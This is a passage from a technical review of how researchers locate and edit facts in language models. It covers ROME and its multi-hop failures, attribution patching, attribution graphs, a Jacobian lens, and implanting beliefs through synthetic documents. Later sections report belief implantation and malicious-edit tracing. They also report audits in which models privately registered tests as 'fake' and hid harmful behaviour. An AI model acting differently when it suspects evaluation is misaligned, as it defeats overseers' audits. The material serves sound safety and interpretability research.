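In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edited models on multi-hop questions, which depend on chains of two to four facts. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, yet the unedited model answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly. After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that depended on them. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its multi-hop accuracy to 19.9%.

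In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons for these failures. They edited GPT-J at different layers and asked it two-step questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" Answering this requires two facts, first that the tallest building is the Burj Khalifa and second that the Burj Khalifa is in the United Arab Emirates. They edited the first fact in 240 cases and the second in 359, and found three patterns of failure.

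1. The edit can sit at the wrong depth. The model has to retrieve the building before it can look up the country, so the first fact needs to be in an earlier layer than the second. Edits to the first fact worked best at layer 5 and edits to the second at layer 20. An editor can't know which role a fact will play in later questions, so no single layer suits both.
2. Edits in higher layers carry over badly to new wordings. When the edited fact was the first one, accuracy on a reworded question about it fell from 92.5% at layer 5 to 31.7% at layer 20. The subject's keys in the original and reworded prompts also became less alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5 and 0.50 at layer 25. ROME passes on less of its change to a key that overlaps less with the edited one, so this explanation is plausible.
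3. The new object crowds out the right answer. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" when asked for the country. After edits at layer 5, this blocked about 30% of the answers that the model would otherwise have got right, compared with 3% in the unedited model.

To address this, He and colleagues write the same fact into several layers. They run ROME separately for each layer on the original model, then load all the edited matrices together. The table shows accuracy on the two-step questions, with specificity and fluency from 100 CounterFact records.

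| Layers edited | First fact edited | Second fact edited | Average | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 | 543.2 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 | 461.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 289.8 |

Six copies nearly doubled the average, but specificity fell from 76.3 to 17.0, so on most prompts about similar subjects the model gave the new object a higher probability than the correct one. One likely reason is that ROME calculates each copy to make the full change by itself, whereas MEMIT divides the change among its layers.

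The gain is also doubtful. All of it comes from edits to the second fact, where the new object is the correct answer to the two-step question. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model that answers "Spain" to almost everything will get the question right. Edits to the first fact, where the answer is something else, did slightly worse with six copies than with one. The loss of specificity probably accounts for at least part of the gain.

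In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) put multi-hop questions to edited chat models as an ordinary user would, whereas He and colleagues had prompted the model to answer at once, without working through the steps. A language model graded how well the answers agreed with the new fact, on a scale converted to 0–100. After ROME edits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.0, Mistral-7B 64.6 and Qwen3.5-9B 65.8, while the unedited models scored between 3.4 and 6.4. For Qwen, 56.7% of the answers got full marks and 24.2% got none, so the model mostly either used the new fact properly or missed it altogether.

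When the edited Qwen model answered correctly, it had worked through the steps in 81.3% of cases. Working through the steps splits a two-step question into two simple ones. The edit only has to work on a simple question, so its depth in the model matters less. Much of the failure on multi-hop questions therefore comes from tests that require an immediate answer, which even the unedited GPT-J often couldn't give. These grades aren't comparable with MQuAKE's percentages, and the models are newer and stronger than GPT-J.

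Ye and colleagues found another problem, this one caused by the editor itself. When they prompted ROME-edited models about a different property of the edited subject, the models preferred the new object to the correct answer in 51% to 67% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. One would expect this from a key that contains no information about the relation. CounterFact's main scores can't detect the problem because they don't cover the subject's other properties.

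Some of this overfitting may be easy to avoid. ROME and MEMIT search for a target vector in large steps (a learning rate of 0.5), and most later editing methods copied this setting. Lowering it to 0.01 in MEMIT reduced overfitting more than a method designed for that purpose did.

### A fact, or a link from a name to a word?

Soon after ROME appeared, a post on the forum LessWrong, *But is it really in Rome?* (Thibodeau, 2022), described what happens when a prompt leaves out the subject's name. The tests were informal, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there if the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When a prompt started from Rome, the model mentioned the Colosseum. When asked about Paris, it still put the Eiffel Tower there. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from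 French to English, but the model still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

A prompt about famous towers in Rome produces no key similar to that of "Eiffel Tower", so the edited matrix returns roughly what it did before. Each direction of a fact therefore needs its own edit, as Meng and colleagues had found. But every CounterFact prompt about the edited fact names the subject, so an editing method can score 100% without changing how the model responds to prompts that name only the object.

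ROME does more than link one word to another. Thibodeau also edited GPT-2 so that cheese came from cow dung instead of milk. The edit had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it made "milk" less likely for all the types of cheese tested, and sometimes changed the model's answer. An edit to "cheddar" affected "cheese" even more than it affected "cheddar". Edits seem to spread to whatever has a similar key, whether or not the change makes sense there. In a hackathon project that Thibodeau cites, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

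The one-way effect is partly a limit of left-to-right models. Guo and colleagues used the two-way attention of diffusion language models to edit in both directions. Given a single statement, their editor hides the object and fits a value that predicts the object from the subject, then hides the subject and fits a second value that predicts the subject from the new object. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B, while published editors for left-to-right models gained less than three points. But the method writes two associations, which a ROME user could also do with two edits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the type of model.

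A reader who commented on Thibodeau's post pointed out that even a perfect editor would face some inconsistencies, because a request to change one fact doesn't determine what else should change. For example, a request to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome doesn't specify which tower is now the famous one in Paris. A benchmark has to count one answer as correct, so an editor that gives a different reasonable answer will score lower.

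### Finding and removing an edit

The earlier checks require the tester to know which fact changed. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked what someone investigating, for example, a malicious edit could learn from the edited weights alone, without the original matrix or the editing prompt.

To find the new object, Youssef and colleagues inserted 600 matrices with known edits into the model, one at a time, and trained the other weights in the edited layer so that the model output each edit's new object. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so only the matrix changed. On new ROME edits, this method named the object 99.4% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 97.6% for GPT-J, 96.5% for Llama 3 and 91.2% for Qwen2.5. For kinds of relation absent from training, accuracy was between 87% and 99.7%. The main practical obstacle is the need to make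 hundreds of edited copies of the same matrix first. Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to ROME's tendency to make the new object far too probable, which also displaces correct answers to multi-hop questions.

To undo an edit, they used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

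A ROME edit adds one rank-one matrix, and if that matrix is large enough, it dominates the first few pieces of the sum. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. Youssef and colleagues deleted the largest pieces and checked whether the model's next word matched the unedited model's. The table gives the results for 310 single edits.

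| Model | Original answer returns, one piece deleted | Original answer returns, best result | Pieces deleted for best result | New object remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 10 | 27.4% |

Removing an edit is easier than recovering the original answer. In GPT-J, the new object was almost gone after 14 deletions, but in about 18% of cases the model gave neither the new nor the original answer, presumably because the deleted pieces also contained things the model needed. A user who still has the original weights can restore them instead. If the old answer returns, that doesn't show where the model had stored it, because ROME only adds to the matrix, and subtracting exactly what it added would always restore the original matrix.

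How easily an edit can be detected depends on the editor used. Easy detection helps someone who suspects tampering, but it can also do harm. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the difference between the weights before and after an edit can reveal what was edited, including private information the edit was meant to remove. They propose a way to disguise that difference.

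## How company laboratories trace computation in their models

The number of runs needed for causal tracing grows quickly. A 20-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 960 hidden states, so with ten noise samples a single fact takes 9,600 restored runs, and 1,000 facts take 9.6 million. Hidden states are also the coarsest components to trace, with only one per token and layer. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, the company's 70-billion-parameter model, which is too many to test with a separate run for each.

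### One gradient instead of 9,600 runs

Attribution patching estimates the effect of restoring each activation instead of measuring it in a separate run. Kramár and colleagues credit the method to a 2022 post by Neel Nanda, though researchers had already used similar estimates to prune networks.

Let $F(h)$ be the probability of "Seattle" in the corrupted run when the researcher sets one hidden state to $h$ and lets the later layers compute as usual. If $h_*$ is the corrupted value of that state, its indirect effect is $F(h_{\text{clean}}) - F(h_*)$. A first-order Taylor expansion around $h_*$ gives

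$$F(h_{\text{clean}}) \approx F(h_*) + (h_{\text{clean}} - h_*)^{\top}\,\nabla F(h_*)$$

so the estimated indirect effect is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (h_{\text{clean}} - h_*)^{\top}\,\nabla F(h_*)$$

The clean run gives $h_{\text{clean}}$ for every state, and the corrupted run gives $h_*$. One backward pass through the corrupted run gives the gradient for all 960 states, because backpropagation goes through every layer anyway. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore cover the whole grid. Ten noise samples require one clean run, ten corrupted runs and ten backward passes, or 21 passes instead of 9,600 runs.

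The estimate is exact only if $F$ is linear between the two states, and softmax alone is enough to make it nonlinear. In the earlier example, restoring a state raises the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Rome" from −4 to −2, and the probability of "Seattle" from 2% to 12%. The slope of the probability at −4 is about 0.018, so the estimated rise is 2 × 0.018, or about 3.5 percentage points, instead of the actual 10. Measuring the logit difference itself avoids this error, but the layers between the restored state and the output also contain nonlinear steps.

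### Two kinds of missed component

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to estimate the effect of every component, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. The exact patching exposes any overestimates. A component whose effect is wrongly estimated as near zero is a bigger problem, because it never gets patched. The researchers found two common causes of such underestimates and called the repaired method AtP\*.

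One cause of error in gradient estimates of a patch's effect is saturated attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first leads by 6 in score, which gives it 99.8% of the attention. If a patch puts the first token 2 behind instead, its share falls to 12%. But the softmax curve is nearly flat at a lead of 6, so the gradient estimate is a drop of only 2 percentage points. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

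The other cause is cancellation. A component can push the answer up directly and push it down through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a ten-layer model where the whole indirect effect runs through one layer, blocking that layer gives 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The sum is 1.08, which the method divides by nine (the number of layers minus one) to get 0.12, close to the true 0.1.

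The team tested these repairs on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One test took neuron activations from a prompt about Beijing and China and put them into a prompt about Barcelona and Spain. The team scored each method by how many forward passes it needed to find the most important components and confirm each one by exact patching. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in random groups, and AtP\* found important components that plain attribution patching had missed. The methods did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text, so they don't seem to need closely matched prompts.

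Of the three worst misses that the repeated backward passes corrected, two were neurons with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. The extra passes are not always worth the computation. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt and matters less in an average over many prompts. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons.

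AtP\* can still miss components, so the team added a statistical check. They patched random subsets of the components that AtP\* ranked low, and compared the effects of subsets that included a given component with those that didn't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any effect that AtP\* missed.

### How far this helps causal tracing

Meng and colleagues restored clean states in a damaged run. Kramár and colleagues mostly did the reverse, putting activations from a second prompt into a clean run. When they tried restoring clean activations instead, on sentences like the one about John and Mary, AtP\* did notably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

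The linear estimate can also fail when a whole hidden state is replaced, because the model divides the running vector by a measure of its length before each module. Suppose the state is (1, 0) and its replacement is (0, 1). Both have length one, so division leaves the replacement unchanged. But the linear estimate gives (1, 1), because the slope at (1, 0) is zero along the vector's own direction. Treating the divisor as a constant fixes this example, but often makes the estimate less accurate when the two states are similar. Kramár and colleagues analysed this problem only theoretically. For whole layers and short prompts, they recommend running the exact patches, which is feasible, and patching in blocks if a long prompt makes that impractical.

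They also evaluated how well AtP\* ranks components, not how accurately it measures their effects, so its estimates can't replace the percentages in a causal trace. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) addresses the accuracy of the estimates. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the estimate's total error. If errors are usually this concentrated, exact patches on a few components would remove most of the error, provided researchers can tell in advance which components to measure.

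### Factual recall at Google

Mor Geva, whose earlier work had treated MLP neurons as key-value memories, studied factual recall with colleagues at Google in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). The team blocked attention connections between hidden states, whereas causal tracing changes the states themselves. For the Space Needle prompt, one would leave the input intact and set the attention from "downtown" to "le", the last token of "Needle", to zero in a few layers. If "Seattle" becomes less likely, the model was using that connection in those layers.

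In the resulting account, the MLP modules in the lower layers add many of the subject's attributes to the state at the subject, and information about the relation travels to the last token. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the attribute that matches the relation, such as Apple for the owner of Beats Music.

The findings of Geva and colleagues mostly agree with the hypothesis that Meng and colleagues drew from their traces, except on attention. In that hypothesis, attention only copies the result to the last token, but Geva and colleagues found that attention heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters. Part of a fact may therefore lie outside the MLP modules, which would be another reason why a trace is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

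Blocking a route doesn't always stop the information from getting through. The state at "is" may have picked up information about the Space Needle in an earlier layer, and "downtown" can still read it from there. So although a large drop in probability is good evidence that a route matters, a small drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The test also removes something from an intact run, so later layers may compensate, as they did in DeepMind's own experiments on removed layers.

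Later that year, DeepMind's interpretability team tried to trace computation at a finer level than whole modules. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They extracted a stack of five MLP layers from a pretrained language model and found that it could do the recall by itself, with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. The stack is in effect a lookup table that converts the combined tokens of a name into a vector from which a linear readout gives the sport.

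This strongly supports the claim that early MLP modules do the recalling, at least for this task, because the team showed that the modules suffice without the rest of the model. The researchers ruled out some simple hypotheses about how the neurons implement the table, but considered that they had mostly failed at the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering it. A causal trace falls well short of that goal, so a bright spot in the grid does not explain how the model looks a fact up.

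In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that models answer prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" using several distinct mechanisms whose contributions to the right answer add up. If recall generally works like this, a method that restores one state at a time will give each mechanism a modest score, and each may look unimportant as a result.

### Patching a 70-billion-parameter model

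All of this work used fairly small models or did not address model size. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), another DeepMind study, applied activation patching to the full Chinchilla. The researchers took it as given that Chinchilla can work out the text of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and asked how it finds the matching letter. Kramár and colleagues group this study with the ROME paper as examples of patching in the restoring direction.

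Activation patching worked at this size without modification, as did two simpler techniques: measuring each component's direct contribution to the scores and inspecting attention patterns. Together they identified a small set of attention heads and MLP modules that produce the letter. The researchers could greatly compress the queries, keys and values of the heads that pick the correct letter without hurting performance. The queries and keys seemed partly to represent an option's place in the list, such as "third item".

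When they replaced the usual letters with random labels, that explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. So the main difficulty, much as with the athletes, was interpreting the components that patching found, rather than the compute needed to patch a model 47 times the size of GPT-2 XL.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a different approach to that obstacle. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids tracing whole MLP modules or attention heads because each plays many unrelated roles. Single neurons are not much better, since many also respond to a mixture of concepts. So the team trained a second network to re-express the MLP computation in smaller units, called features, that a person can more often interpret.

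This second network is a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer $l$, it reads the running vector $x^{(l)}$ and computes feature activations

$$a^{(l)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{(l)}\,x^{(l)}\big)$$

where JumpReLU sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Features from layer $l$ and all earlier layers then jointly reconstruct the output of the MLP module:

$$\hat m^{(l)} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{dec}^{\,l' \to l}\,a^{(l')}$$

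Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so only about a hundred are active at any one token. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

Swapping the MLP modules for their reconstructions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. This excludes prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

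For any single prompt, the researchers close this gap by adding the missing part of each MLP output back in as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors that rescale the running vector at the values from the original run. The output now matches the original exactly, and everything between one feature and the next is linear. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then

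$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ sums over all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$. The total input to $t$ is the sum of these influences, along with those from the token embeddings and the error terms. The result is a graph of features and influences that leads from the prompt to the predicted word. It can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so the team prunes it. Their default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

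The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is a derivative, so an attribution graph resembles attribution patching, which approximates a nonlinear function by its slope. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the nonlinear parts, which makes the slope exact for the frozen model. The real model might respond differently, however, and a graph can describe the wrong mechanism even when it reproduces the output perfectly.

The team tests each graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The changes generally went in the predicted direction, with some deviations. Each check is a form of activation patching that alters activations only along one feature's direction.

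Because the method freezes attention, a graph also shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. When the test model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph gave "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by influencing where the model attends, which their method leaves out. In the Space Needle example, a graph could show the city's features reaching the last token, but not how that token came to attend to "le".

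### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known example of an attribution graph concerns a two-step question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper from March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

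In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features' activity with activity from California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt had not changed, so the answer must depend on an internal representation of the state.

Causal tracing would probably have picked out the token "Dallas" and the last token, with some range of layers at each. Its scores cannot represent Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An interchange intervention could test for Texas, but only after someone had proposed it as a variable and guessed where to look. The graph suggests the intermediate step without anyone having to propose it first, although a person still has to interpret and label the features.

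The method spread beyond Anthropic within months. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that builds the graphs for popular open models and lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graphs, researchers from Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode joined Anthropic's in replicating and extending the work.

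### Exchanging words inside Claude in 2026

An Anthropic paper of July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, returned to two-step questions with a tool that needs no second network. The Jacobian lens starts from the same derivatives as attribution patching but averages them over many contexts. For each layer $l$, the researchers compute

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right]$$

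over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_l$, and the result by the unembedding matrix, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The top words are those that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. Each word also gets its own direction $v$ in each layer, which the researchers can use to change a state.

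To exchange two words, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$, read off the state's coordinates $c = V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse), swap them to get $c'$, and write the result back:

$$h' = h + V(c' - c)$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" and "ant" in the model's state at every token, while leaving the rest of the state unchanged, changed the answer to "6".

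Across 50 such questions, swaps made the expected new answer the top prediction in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the two-step reading, because both swaps should work at the same depth if the direction for "ant" simply contained some "6".

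The researchers also compared their directions with a more conventional representation, the average of hidden states from other prompts that imply the same intermediate concept. For 90 two-step questions, they split this average into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 6% of trials.

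A further experiment used facts more like those ROME edits. The researchers swapped one country for another, such as France for China, in prompts about its capital, language and continent. They also swapped months, animals and numbers. The same swap should give the correct new answer to every question. It did so in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Countries worked best and numbers worst. The swap makes the model treat one subject as another for a single run, whereas ROME must keep the subject the same and change one fact about it.

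It is unclear how much ordinary factual recall depends on these directions. When the team deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a wide band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly all its accuracy on two-step questions but did about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The team classes one-step recall among the "automatic" tasks that don't need the lens directions. Yet after the deletion, Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering choices. Perhaps the answer options in MMLU help the model, or perhaps many trivia questions have hidden steps.

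The lens's readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the model. Causal tracing found its most interesting result, the early site in GPT-2 XL, within that range of depth, at layer 15 of 48 (31% of the way up). If Claude looks up subjects at a similar depth, the lens would miss much of the process. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, which rules out "Space Needle" unless one uses the extensions the researchers propose.

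The same paper uses older techniques as checks. When Opus 4.5 processed the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens readings showed 21, then 42, then 49 at increasing depth. The team used activation patching to confirm that these depths mattered for the calculation. They also altered input embeddings, as in causal tracing, but did so by blending the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. The hidden state followed the blend smoothly in early layers, then settled on one country or the other from about 38% of the way through the layers.

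Anthropic uses the lens in safety audits. In some behavioural tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings although the model had not written them. Deleting the representations of these words sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour.

### Patching without the noise

By the standards set out at the start for adoption, scaling and superseding, activation patching in general has done well in these two companies.

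| Work | What the researchers change | Verdict on activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| AtP\* | One component, using its value from a second prompt | Scaled, in models of up to 12 billion parameters |
| Attention blocking | A route between two tokens | Adopted in an altered form |
| *Fact Finding* | A stack of MLP layers, run separately | Same question as causal tracing, different method |
| Chinchilla study | Components in a 70-billion-parameter company model | Adopted |
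| Attribution graphs | Learned features | Superseded as the main tool, adopted as a check |
| Jacobian lens | The directions of two words | Adopted for swaps and as a check |

The conclusion about AtP\* is the best supported, because Kramár and colleagues compared their estimates with exact patches and counted the runs saved. The conclusion that attribution graphs supersede causal tracing rests on the reason Ameisen and colleagues give for preferring features to whole components. They did not run both methods on the same facts to see which predicts interventions better, so they have not shown that attribution graphs are an improvement. These conclusions apply only to Google and Anthropic and do not show what OpenAI or Meta do. They also rely on research papers, which are weaker evidence of routine use than system cards would be.

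The company methods described here do not use the noise-based version in the ROME paper. Kramár and colleagues use "noise" prompt to mean an ordinary second prompt, like the one about Beijing. Their definition deliberately excludes activations that no real input produces, which rules out noisy embeddings. Geva's team left the input intact, and Anthropic's graphs and word swaps need no corrupted run.

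Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with swapped subjects gives a technical reason for this choice. That comparison and Google's later practice are fair evidence that real prompts have replaced noise for this job there. Follow-ups to the ROME paper still use noise, which makes their results comparable with the original traces.

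## How company laboratories change what a model knows

Meng and colleagues built ROME to test a claim about how models store facts, but companies also need to change what a model treats as true. A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and some of what it learned is wrong or dangerous. Anthropic has described its own approach in some detail. Its researchers have a language model write thousands of documents in which the new fact is already true, then train the target model on them instead of looking for a layer or matrix to edit.

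### Training on documents that assume the fact

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, with one member each from the data company Scale AI and MATS, a research training programme. One of their false facts is that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, and summarize it as a list of key facts.
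2. For each key fact, have a language model list the kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles, and plan several documents of each kind.
3. Have the model write the documents, then criticize and revise each one.
4. Fine-tune the target model on the results by ordinary next-word prediction, as if they were more pretraining text. The main experiments used 40,000 documents per fact and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

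Revising the drafts helped only modestly once the team fixed a bug that had made revision seem much more important. The bug, which they found two months after publication, had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so the drafts sometimes contradicted that context. A later guide, *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, recommends starting with about five documents, reading them, and correcting the description before generating the rest.

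The universe context can also specify what else should change along with the edited fact, which a ROME request can't do. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of the year might change too, or something might keep it the same. A few paragraphs of description are enough to specify which.

Wang and colleagues say a model believes a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts. In their hardest test, the model sees both the true and the false version and judges which is more likely. The models accepted most of the false facts, though not the most implausible ones. After training on a false cubic law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the law to solve a physics problem but rejected it when shown both versions side by side. The method can also teach a model about true events after its cutoff date, and synthetic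 documents did this about as well as real ones, and sometimes better.

The team also tried to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge by teaching it false knowledge. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on wrong instructions for four hazardous tasks, then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. The model almost always gave the wrong instructions. The correct ones may still be in the weights, though, and retraining might bring them back. The fine-tuned models were also slightly less safe. Their score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and one automated attack worked on them but not on the original.

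### Documents against direct edits

The comparison most relevant to ROME came six months later, when *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested synthetic documents against prompting and AlphaEdit, the most durable of ROME's descendants. Stewart Slocum did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Samuel Marks and Rowan Wang of Anthropic supervised it. The other authors were at EPFL in Switzerland, ENS Paris-Saclay, MATS, Constellation and Redwood Research.

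They used 24 false facts of four kinds and, in the main experiments, implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Kind of fact | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
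| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best. For AlphaEdit, they broke the universe context into single-sentence claims and had Claude rephrase each one as a subject with an old and a new object. For the third method, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

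To measure generality, the researchers had the model carry out a task that involved the fact (such as writing code for a smart oven), answer questions about the fact's consequences, and make rough estimates several steps removed from it. In the cake example, one estimate was a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. To measure robustness, the researchers told the model "You were just finetuned on something false", asked it to criticize a text that stated the fact, or had Claude argue against the fact for four turns. Claude also judged the answers.

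| Test | Best system prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, consequences and estimates | Model uses the fact | Model mostly doesn't | Model uses the fact |
| Instruction to doubt its training | Large drop | Fails | Slight drop |
| Four-turn debate | Model often gives the fact up | Fails | Model usually keeps it |

The results in the last column were good, with egregious facts the main exception. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Models trained on documents sometimes tried to persuade Claude during the debate by citing details from the universe context.

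Longer reasoning didn't undo the training either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that current reasoning training does little to reward models for questioning their existing beliefs, so the result may not hold for later models.

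They also tested the models' hidden states with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. It classified most implanted facts as true, whether they came from documents or from a prompt. But the prompted models readily dropped those same facts when challenged, so a "true" result from this probe is poor evidence that a model will keep to a fact under challenge. A stricter test used 60 topics in Llama 3.1 8B: 20 with implanted false facts, 20 with implanted true facts and 20 left alone. They trained a probe on 59 topics to tell true from false and tested it on the remaining one. It identified most of the false facts. The ones it missed came from documents about plausible events, including all the events dated after the model's training cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

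### Why the edits did worse

The claims were poorly suited to AlphaEdit. One was that an abortion amendment in Kansas had passed in 2022 by 52% to 48%. If the edit mentions only "the amendment", the model can't connect it to the other claims about Kansas. If the edit spells out the context, the activations at the subject's last token also reflect all the words before it, and AlphaEdit attaches the new value to that particular sentence. Adding many more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

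The comparison therefore shows that AlphaEdit is bad at implanting a detailed story, which is a different task from changing the location of one landmark. The study's supervisors had also developed the rival method and helped design the tests on which it won. Still, the result fits what other groups found when they asked edited models about the consequences of an edit.

A smaller experiment helps to explain it. Slocum and colleagues didn't retrain all the weights. They used low-rank adapters, which leave a matrix $W$ alone and train a small addition to it:

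$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, and the main experiments used $r = 64$. With $r = 1$, the addition has the same rank-one form as a ROME edit. After one pass through the documents, rank-one adapters did much worse than rank-64 adapters, but after ten passes they implanted the facts strongly. Adapters usually change many matrices at once, so this isn't a direct test of ROME, but it suggests that the rank-one form isn't what makes an edit shallow.

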